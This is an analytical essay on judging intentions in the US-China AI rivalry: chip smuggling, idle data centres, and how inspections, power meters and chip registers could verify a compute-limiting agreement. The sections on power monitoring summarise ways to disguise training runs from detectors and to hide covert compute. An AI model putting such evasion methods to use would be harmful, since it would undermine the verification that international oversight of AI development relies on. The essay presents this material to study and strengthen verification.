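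Large, half-empty data centres were common in China in 2025. MIT Technology Review reported in March that Chinese developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that, according to local media, up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Many investors had no experience of AI and were following a trend or seeking subsidies. In July Reuters reported that Chinese data centres were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. Demand has grown considerably since, so these rates may be out of date. But with so much capacity unused, an American analyst who found a large Chinese data centre with little activity learned very little about Chinese aims.

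Observers can misread American construction in similar ways. Developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, which makes planned demand look larger than it is. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. Someone counting Microsoft's chip purchases would have overestimated the compute it was using.

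Sales records were also ambiguous. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Some Americans suspected that the difference was going to China. Nvidia said that international companies use Singapore to centralise their invoices. Both explanations could be true of different orders, and the total does not show how much each accounts for.

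A lack of purchases is equally hard to interpret. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought it was probably many years behind in doing so. But Chinese companies would also order few H200s if they could rent better chips abroad or smuggle them in, or if their government discouraged them from buying H200s, as it had with other Nvidia chips in 2025.

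Published models set only a lower limit on what a developer can do. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model before release, and that Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry that their companies' unreleased models are too powerful to launch safely. Either country would underestimate its rival if it assumed the rival's published models were its best. Safety reports have been little help, since one analysis that Thorbecke cites found that only 3.6% of 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 had one.

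Hiring is the weakest sign. A company that advertises for specialists in training models across many data centres may be planning to hide its work in small buildings, or it may be unable to get enough electricity in one place.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had reported training the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the American export rules of 2022, and Washington banned its export to China a year later.

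Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not admit because US export rules barred them from China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated 50,000 chips, but its count covered the whole family that includes the H100. It put the total at about 10,000 H100s, about 10,000 H800s, and mostly H20s for the rest, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China. By that estimate, about a fifth of the stock was of a type Nvidia could not have sold there, whereas Wang's claim implied that all of it was illicit.

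DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips doesn't conflict with either estimate. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run, and DeepSeek had said that its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless assumed that DeepSeek had needed only 2,048 chips for all its work, and concluded that export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek's stock seemed to include legal chips, chips bought before a ban and some that were very likely smuggled, and he saw this as a reason for stricter controls.

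The American government later supported the more suspicious account without publishing its evidence. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Outsiders could not check the official's intelligence, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in finding no smuggling.

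In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newest generation. Smugglers had supposedly installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to approve the sites, and then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and thought the idea far-fetched. If the report was right, passing one inspection was poor evidence of compliance, because inspectors would have seen the same racks of chips in a legitimate data centre.

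Even if DeepSeek used smuggled chips, that would reveal little about its aims, because a company that only wanted to sell a good chatbot would want the best chips as much as one working for the army.

### The data centres in the western deserts

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on investment approvals and tender documents for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. The developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, mostly types the United States had banned from export to China. The documents did not show how the developers would get the chips.

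These plans could be evidence of a smuggling network large enough to supply a national programme. But the government had also encouraged Chinese developers since 2022 to move computing to the west, where land is cheap and wind and solar power are plentiful. A developer seeking approval might also name the most impressive chip available, whether or not it could buy any. Announcing a smuggling plan in a public tender would be odd, though officials who did not regard American rules as binding may have seen no reason to hide it.

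American officials told Bloomberg that they believed there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China. If that estimate was close, the developers were planning for more than four times the country's illicit supply, and much of the plan was probably wishful. If the estimate was far too low, the plans could have been realistic. Photographs of the buildings alone could not show which was true, because an empty hall and a full one look much the same from above until the cooling starts.

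The planned total was also modest. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 115,000 chips would need about 160 megawatts, while a single OpenAI site under construction in Abilene, Texas, was to have 1,200. Even if the developers had obtained every chip, the desert sites would not have given China a lead.

### China's questions about backdoors

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip to China after banning sales in April.

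The regulator published no technical evidence. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American experts considered the technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips mature. The first claim was correct, as Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May that would have required exporters of advanced chips to be able to verify the chips' location. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors, and later that they had no kill switches or spyware.

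Many Americans thought Beijing was inventing a danger to push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips or to gain leverage in trade talks. The timing supports this view, and in the following weeks the Chinese government did discourage companies from buying the H20. But a Chinese official could see the events differently, because Washington had banned the chip, proposed to track such chips, and then suddenly offered to sell it again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

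The proposed law was evidence that some Americans wanted tracking, which makes a backdoor somewhat more likely. It did not show that Nvidia had built one, and lawmakers' belief that a new law was necessary suggests that the chips did not already have the function. In August Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The devices were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips. So Beijing was right to suspect that Americans were tracking some hardware, but the charge against the H20 remained unproved.

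Nvidia's denial is weak evidence by itself, because the company would have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed. But it had a strong reason not to build one, since the discovery of a backdoor would have destroyed its sales abroad.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may be able to use them abroad. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia that March, each carrying 15 hard drives of data, to train AI models on rented servers. In November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training new models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

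These companies were not necessarily breaking any law. American rules governed where exporters could send the chips, but mostly did not limit who could rent them afterwards. Renting abroad is normal business for a company with users all over the world. Many people in Washington still saw it as evasion, because it gave Chinese developers the compute that the controls were meant to deny them. The disagreement resembles the one over the SS-19 missile, which complied with the text of SALT I but defeated what Americans had thought was the agreement's purpose. Unlike SALT I, however, the chip rules were written by the United States alone, and it could change them.

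In November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

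The new test depends on who owns the customer, which satellite images cannot show. Whether a building in Malaysia needs a licence can depend on its contracts, even if the chips and power supply are the same. If a Chinese company rented chips in October and was still renting them in December, the arrangement might have become illegal without any change in the company's plans.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council produced the rule, and the Treasury was also leading the AI talks. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington was discussing cooperation while tightening chip controls. An American could answer that chip controls had never been part of the talks, so nobody had broken a promise. The rule is weak evidence of American aims, because a government would have closed this gap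 whether it wanted only to keep chips from the Chinese army or to hold back China's economy.

### Chinese readings of American building and chip controls

Chinese officials and commentators generally describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. The Business Times reported during the September summit that Beijing had criticised them for constraining Chinese companies. Asia Times found that Chinese state media and commentators took the American request for AI talks as a sign of fear. They argued that Washington was losing the race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, and predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further. The November rule fulfilled that prediction, but it is limited evidence that Washington feared losing, since Washington might also have tightened controls because it was confident of its lead and wanted to protect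 it.

Beijing was equally suspicious of American warnings about AI. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow development as another way of holding China back. It would be natural to suspect a leading country of this, since a freeze would preserve its lead. But American researchers were also urging their own companies to slow down, which is harder to explain as an attempt to hold China back.

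A Chinese analyst looking for hostile aims behind American data centre construction could have cited several American plans and statements. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Trump's AI plan that July, *Winning the Race*, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) points out that a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 ordered an "AI-first" military and referred to "the AI arms race" as a settled fact. An American analyst would probably have treated the same sentences in a Chinese document as proof of hostile intent.

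Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, read the American building boom as ordinary speculation. In March 2025 he said that he saw the beginnings of a bubble and worried about people building data centres without customers in mind. As a competitor, he had reasons to play down American spending, but he also knew the business, and Alibaba was itself investing heavily in data centres. The commercial and military readings of the boom can both be partly right, because investors may build for profit and their government may still count on using the result for military advantage.

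Other Chinese statements suggest that officials and companies had different worries from the Americans. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that it put deepfakes and foreign influence operations first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. A government with these fears might build a lot of compute to police its own internet. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up. Xu meant that China was behind, but someone in Washington could read his remarks as a declaration that it was racing.

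### Who holds which view of the rivalry

In Washington, Bessent has made the most prominent statements of a deterrence-type view. In June 2026, he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). His evidence included "dangerous" Chinese models that he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. This supports concern about the models but is weak evidence of Beijing's intent, because anyone can download them and attackers use whatever tools they can get.

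The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* that a freeze on AI development would hand the advantage to Beijing. He relies on Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says that a lost lead in AI may be impossible to recover. In the Cold War the United States could catch up by building more missiles, but a country whose AI helps to build better AI would keep pulling ahead.

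This argument is about the technology and does not depend on a particular view of China's aims. If it is right, a China that wants only security has the same reason to race as one that wants to dominate, because neither could catch up if it fell behind. Racing would then be almost useless as evidence of what China wants. Thiessen uses this premise to argue for going faster, but it also describes an unusually severe security dilemma.

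Amodei has urged developers to slow frontier development, but he also maintains that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. This is the main question in the spiral model, and people who assume Beijing knows it has nothing to fear from American AI will not think to ask it.

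Thorbecke is also closer to the spiral model, though she admits that distrust is high and says she is sceptical of the talks. She cites the Chinese government's plans for AI legislation, a September policy document that added loss of control to its list of risks, and a series of new safety measures by Chinese companies. She also argues that a party so concerned with control has little reason to let machines escape its control. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation. Another analysis by Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for such cooperation promising.

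Statements like Tang's are weak evidence of intent, because an ambitious rival would make them too. Moonshot's decision to weaken its model's hacking abilities is better evidence, because the company gave up something useful. But this was one company's decision about a model for the public, and it doesn't show what the Chinese government might be building for itself. Thorbecke's point about control is plausible, but a government can fear losing control of its AI and still want to use it against others.

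Bessent does not fit neatly into either camp. In the same weeks that he called for keeping the American lead, he promoted the new dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. These statements make sense together if he thinks China is both ambitious and afraid, the kind of rival that Glaser said the two models leave out.

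## How an unexplained data centre would be judged under an AI agreement

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement between the United States and China to examine how limits on AI might work. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on advanced chips, and let the other monitor it. Undeclared training above that threshold would be a violation. AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if it suspected a violation.

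The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was training without capping what either could build. Daley thinks rivals might accept this if both expected to go on developing AI and neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that thought its lead could become decisive would have little reason to give warning. He assumes a bargain is possible and doesn't try to prove it.

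### A building missing from the records

Suppose American satellites find a large building in western China that isn't in the agreement's records. Its cooling equipment has run at a high, steady rate for weeks, so something inside is using a lot of electricity. The same reasoning would apply if Chinese analysts found such a building in Texas.

The data centre's absence from the records does not prove a violation, because the agreement requires countries to declare training runs, not buildings. Its operator may have had to keep records, depending on how the agreement defines a large cluster.

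There are three main explanations. The site may be used for a forbidden training run. It may be used for secret work that the agreement permits, such as running military AI models or training smaller ones. Or it may be a speculative project with few working chips. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| | Forbidden run | Permitted secret work | Idle or speculative site |
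|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing steady high power | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Suspicious analyst, before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Suspicious analyst, after | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| Trusting analyst, before | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Trusting analyst, after | 14% | 79% | 7% |

The suspicious analyst's result comes from multiplying the prior for each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. These add up to 0.53, so the probability of the first explanation is 0.40 / 0.53, or about 75%.

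The steady power almost rules out an idle site, but it is only twice as likely if the site is hosting a forbidden run as if it is doing permitted secret work. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which of those two was more likely to begin with. An analyst who forgot about permitted secret work, and initially thought the other two explanations equally likely, would put the chance of a forbidden run at 94%.

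The United States then asks to inspect the site. The next table shows the chance of each outcome under each explanation, and what each of the two analysts would believe after it.

| | If forbidden run | If permitted secret work | If idle | Suspicious analyst | Trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | – | – | – | 75% | 14% |
| China refuses | 90% | 50% | 30% | 85% | 24% |
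| Inspectors go in and find nothing | 10% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 2% |

As before, an observer who mainly fears false alarms might accuse only when the probability of a violation is above 80%, and one who mainly fears missed violations when it is above 33%. After a refusal, the suspicious analyst's estimate is above both thresholds and the trusting analyst's is below both, so whether they would accuse China depends only on their priors. After an inspection that finds nothing, both estimates are below 33%, so neither analyst would accuse China, though they still disagree about the site.

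The figures of 25% and 2% assume that China had no choice about the inspection. If China could have refused but agreed, its consent alone would lower the two estimates to 37% and 3% before the inspectors arrived. But the consent and the clean result are not independent evidence, because a guilty government that lets inspectors in probably expects to fool them.

### Why a refusal reveals so little

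In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have checked whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also have spied. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley points out that no seismologist had calculated either number, and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate.

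A data centre poses the same problem. To check whether a training run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask about the number of chips, the connections between them, the network traffic and what the chips are running. From the answers, they could also learn how quickly China can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how its best laboratories train their models. A government doing secret but permitted work therefore has nearly as much reason to refuse to answer as one that is cheating.

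How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how often innocent governments refuse. The next table varies only that rate and keeps the chance that a guilty government refuses at 90%.

| How often an innocent government refuses | Suspicious analyst after a refusal | Trusting analyst after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for secret work, 60% for an idle site | 78% | 16% |
| 50% for secret work, 30% for an idle site | 85% | 24% |
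| 10% for either | 97% | 60% |

If governments strongly fear espionage, a refusal to allow an inspection barely changes either analyst's judgment. If inspections revealed almost no secrets, innocent governments would seldom refuse, and even the trusting analyst would think a government that refused was probably cheating. Protecting the inspected country's secrets would therefore help the country requesting the inspection, because a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

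Inspections would need what Daley calls "filterability", which means that inspectors can learn whether a site complies and nothing else, and that the inspected country can check what they collected and kept. He thinks it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow verification tasks, but these cover far less than a whole agreement would.

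He also expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival in doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid. Better AI could speed this up, because software that finds a forbidden run in a set of records could also use them to work out a laboratory's schedule. A government would also have to worry about what future systems might find in data it had already handed over.

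Each step in this argument has a Cold War precedent, but Daley does not show that the cycle must continue. The last row of the table suggests one way to stop it. Daley intends his own remedies to slow the cycle, and he doubts that anything would end it.

### What would differ from the Cold War

Much of the Cold War experience would carry over. Negotiators would have to decide whether several companies training parts of one model counts as one training run or several, and a vague answer would cause trouble, as the failure to define a "heavy" missile did. A habitually secretive government would again look guilty. Even proof of a forbidden run would not show what China wanted, since a frightened government might train a powerful model as insurance.

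The biggest difference from the Krasnoyarsk radar is speed. The Soviets had been building the radar for about two years when the Americans noticed it, and the two governments then argued about it for six more. A large training run lasts days to months. If monitors detect it only after the model has been trained and copied, Daley says, they have provided "information, not a warning". The remedy is also harder, because a government could keep the model after closing the data centre, whereas the Soviets could demolish the radar.

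Dual use is a problem for most weapons technology, though to different degrees. Daley borrows a comparison from political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and useful for little else, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs. A computing cluster is somewhere in between, because it is as conspicuous as a silo field but the same chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather.

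Private ownership adds a doubt that hardly existed with Soviet radars. Moscow knew what it was building at Krasnoyarsk, but a government asked about a private data centre may have to find out who is renting it and what for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal who uses it, because some rental deals are secret. A slow or confused answer from Beijing would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than Moscow's false answer about Krasnoyarsk.

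Analysts could also infer something about the radar's purpose from its tilt and wavelength. A computation has no visible features that show its purpose, and it may leave no trace afterwards. Pathologists in Sverdlovsk kept tissue from the anthrax victims for 13 years, but a data centre's operator can delete a cluster's logs and reassign its chips within hours. The 10% chance that inspectors would miss a forbidden run is therefore optimistic unless they arrive quickly. If a delay raised that chance to 50%, a clean inspection would lower the suspicious analyst's estimate only from 75% to 63%.

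Finally, neither analyst has a record of past behaviour under such an agreement to base a prior on, whereas those who judged Soviet compliance in the 1980s could at least draw on a decade of earlier disputes.

### Writing down predictions first

Before asking for access, analysts could write down what they would expect to find under each explanation. A forbidden run should need dense connections between thousands of chips and show a regular rhythm in its power use. A site that answers users' questions would probably be busier at some hours than others. If an inspection found no dense connections, the written record would prevent anyone from deciding afterwards that forbidden runs did not need them. American officials revised their explanation in this way when they decided that pollen was part of the yellow rain weapon.

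Governments could also have different people assess the evidence and the rival's intentions. One group would estimate how likely the steady power use is under each explanation, without knowing which country owned the site. Another would estimate how likely that country was to cheat, without seeing the photographs. In the worked case, officials would then see that the two analysts agreed about the evidence and differed only about China.

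Neither practice needs new technology or Chinese consent, so an intelligence agency could begin immediately. But the separation can't be complete, since the first group would need to know how often that country does secret military computing. A cheat would also learn from published predictions what to hide. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearances, trusted by both sides, could keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

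### What meters and records could add

Better evidence could make prior beliefs about a rival's intent matter less. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so a site's power use pulses. A meter on the incoming cable could detect this pulse, whereas the cooling equipment would look steady from orbit whether or not the site was training a model. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) predicted the power patterns of training and of inference (running finished models), then built a detector that follows the pulse as it speeds up and slows down.

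In their simulations it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm on 1% of inference workloads, a likelihood ratio of about 96. If the only innocent explanations were inference and an idle site, and an idle site set off the alarm no more often than inference did, the reading would matter far more than what either analyst had believed beforehand. An alarm would move the trusting analyst from 14% to 94%, and no alarm would move the suspicious analyst from 75% to 11%.

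Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid much of it. The most effective version went undetected in 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small real experiment, this version needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

These results come almost entirely from simulated power data, and the team had not checked its model of inference against real measurements. The pulse that the detector picks up also doesn't identify the kind of work being done. Some ordinary jobs that process data in large batches may produce a similar pulse, and so would a permitted training run below the threshold. If the secret work in the Chinese building were permitted small-scale training, it would set off the alarm just as a banned run would, and the likelihood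 ratio would fall to about 1. A large battery between the chips and the meter might also smooth out the pulse.

In a laboratory test described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for AI models that were new to it. The four methods they tested for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69%. But the probe has to sit next to the chip, and they tried it on only one.

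Daley's threshold concerns the amount of computation, which is harder to measure. The energy a chip uses per calculation depends on its voltage, the precision of the numbers and even their values, all of which the operator controls. An operator could therefore cheat by doing the declared work with less energy and using the energy saved for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measurements on Nvidia A100 chips imply that if monitors relied on power readings alone, hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In practice, the team hid 41%. With the most favourable extra checks, such as letting the monitors repeat the declared work, the worst-case limit fell to about 6%. Power readings are therefore better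 for detecting training than for measuring how much is taking place.

Records could fill some of that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that monitors store a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. Monitors could then check past work without reading the data at the time, but the method would not cover undeclared sites.

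For the building in the example, the more useful record is a register that tracks every chip from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. If the register were complete, the secretariat could ask whose chips the building contained. If every chip were accounted for at other sites, a forbidden training run in the building would be much less likely.

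No register of computing capacity is close to complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the weakest part of enforcement. It cites estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones.

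Supporters of an agreement answer that a small amount of undeclared compute would not matter. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed US-China deal called Plan A, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project could not keep up with the declared ones. But 1% of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000. Whether that matters depends on how fast the declared projects advance, and an agreement that slowed them would make a hidden cluster more valuable.

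### Inspectors, witnesses and joint trials

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect a determined cheat to get around the hardware until researchers solve a long list of problems. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner.

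Training a leading model has involved hundreds of people (OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4), and one of them might talk. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, and AI systems now do much of the work that would once have required more people. The absence of a whistleblower from the Chinese site would therefore be only slight evidence that the site was innocent.

Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could also start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, although most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. The political difficulty is access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so the convention shows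 that states will sign such a clause but not how they behave when another member invokes it.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusing an inspection as a procedural violation and presume that the refusal hides a more serious one. If nothing else changed, and the trusting analyst's priors were right, that presumption would be wrong about three times in four. But the rule would probably change behaviour, because an innocent government would have more reason to let inspectors in. The remaining refusals would then be more suspicious. An innocent government might also refuse to sign the agreement unless the inspections protected its secrets.

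Joint trials could establish how often innocent work sets off an alarm. American and Chinese engineers could install meters at known data centres in both countries, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. A government that had seen its own sites set off false alarms would find it harder to treat every foreign alarm as proof of a violation.

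Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing monitoring methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty. Daley cites their work as evidence that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, but thinks AI is moving too fast for another effort that long. He wants short rounds of testing, beginning unofficially if necessary. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, so Chinese researchers could already check the results or try to defeat the detector.

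### Whether private talks would shelter a cheat

Baker and colleagues also suggest that a monitoring side with ambiguous findings first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission. It could then investigate the site more closely, ask for more intrusive access, demand that the other side switch the site off during the investigation, or impose a partial penalty. The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) settled several such questions in private during the 1970s, but the new US-China incident channel does not have that role.

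People who hold the deterrence model will object that private talks give a cheat more time and let officials who want to save an agreement hide violations of it. Podvig and Woolf describe a good example. The 1991 START treaty barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to differ visibly from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24, though the two were essentially identical. In the treaty's private commission, the parties agreed that a red-painted box on the RS-24's canister would count as the visible difference.

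Podvig and Woolf present this as a success for flexible diplomacy. They also acknowledge that Russia could deploy hundreds of warheads that the treaty would otherwise have prevented, and that Washington never raised the missile as a compliance concern. Given those facts, it seems fair to object that the commission gave both governments a respectable way to ignore a rule.

But Washington made that choice, not the commission. It had decided that it did not want a dispute, and it could have ignored the missile without any commission. When it did want a dispute, over the Krasnoyarsk radar, it complained in the SCC and in public at the same time. According to Podvig and Woolf, Soviet representatives had to concede in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space, which undermined their own defence of it.

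The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile suggests that avoiding private talks has drawbacks too. The treaty's commission did not meet on the issue until late 2016, more than two years after Washington publicly accused Russia of a violation. Washington never gave Moscow its main evidence, so the two sides never agreed even on the facts. Russia might have denied everything anyway, but when an accuser shares no evidence, third countries also find it harder to tell an honest denial from a false one.

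The objection is stronger for AI because delay does more harm. Four years of talks about Soviet silos did little harm because the silos could not quickly be converted to another use, but a training run could finish before four months of talks about a data centre ended. A private body would therefore need deadlines, perhaps a few days for a government to explain the site and a few more to admit inspectors, after which the other government could make its concerns public.

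A temporary shutdown would fit those deadlines better than a longer argument. The United States could confirm it by satellite, because the cooling equipment would stop, and no inspector would have to see inside. The test would be imperfect, because operators could save a half-trained model and resume training elsewhere, and a site that runs military systems may have good reason to stay on. But a government that fears only espionage could shut down a data centre without revealing any secrets, so refusing a shutdown would be stronger evidence of a violation than refusing an inspection.
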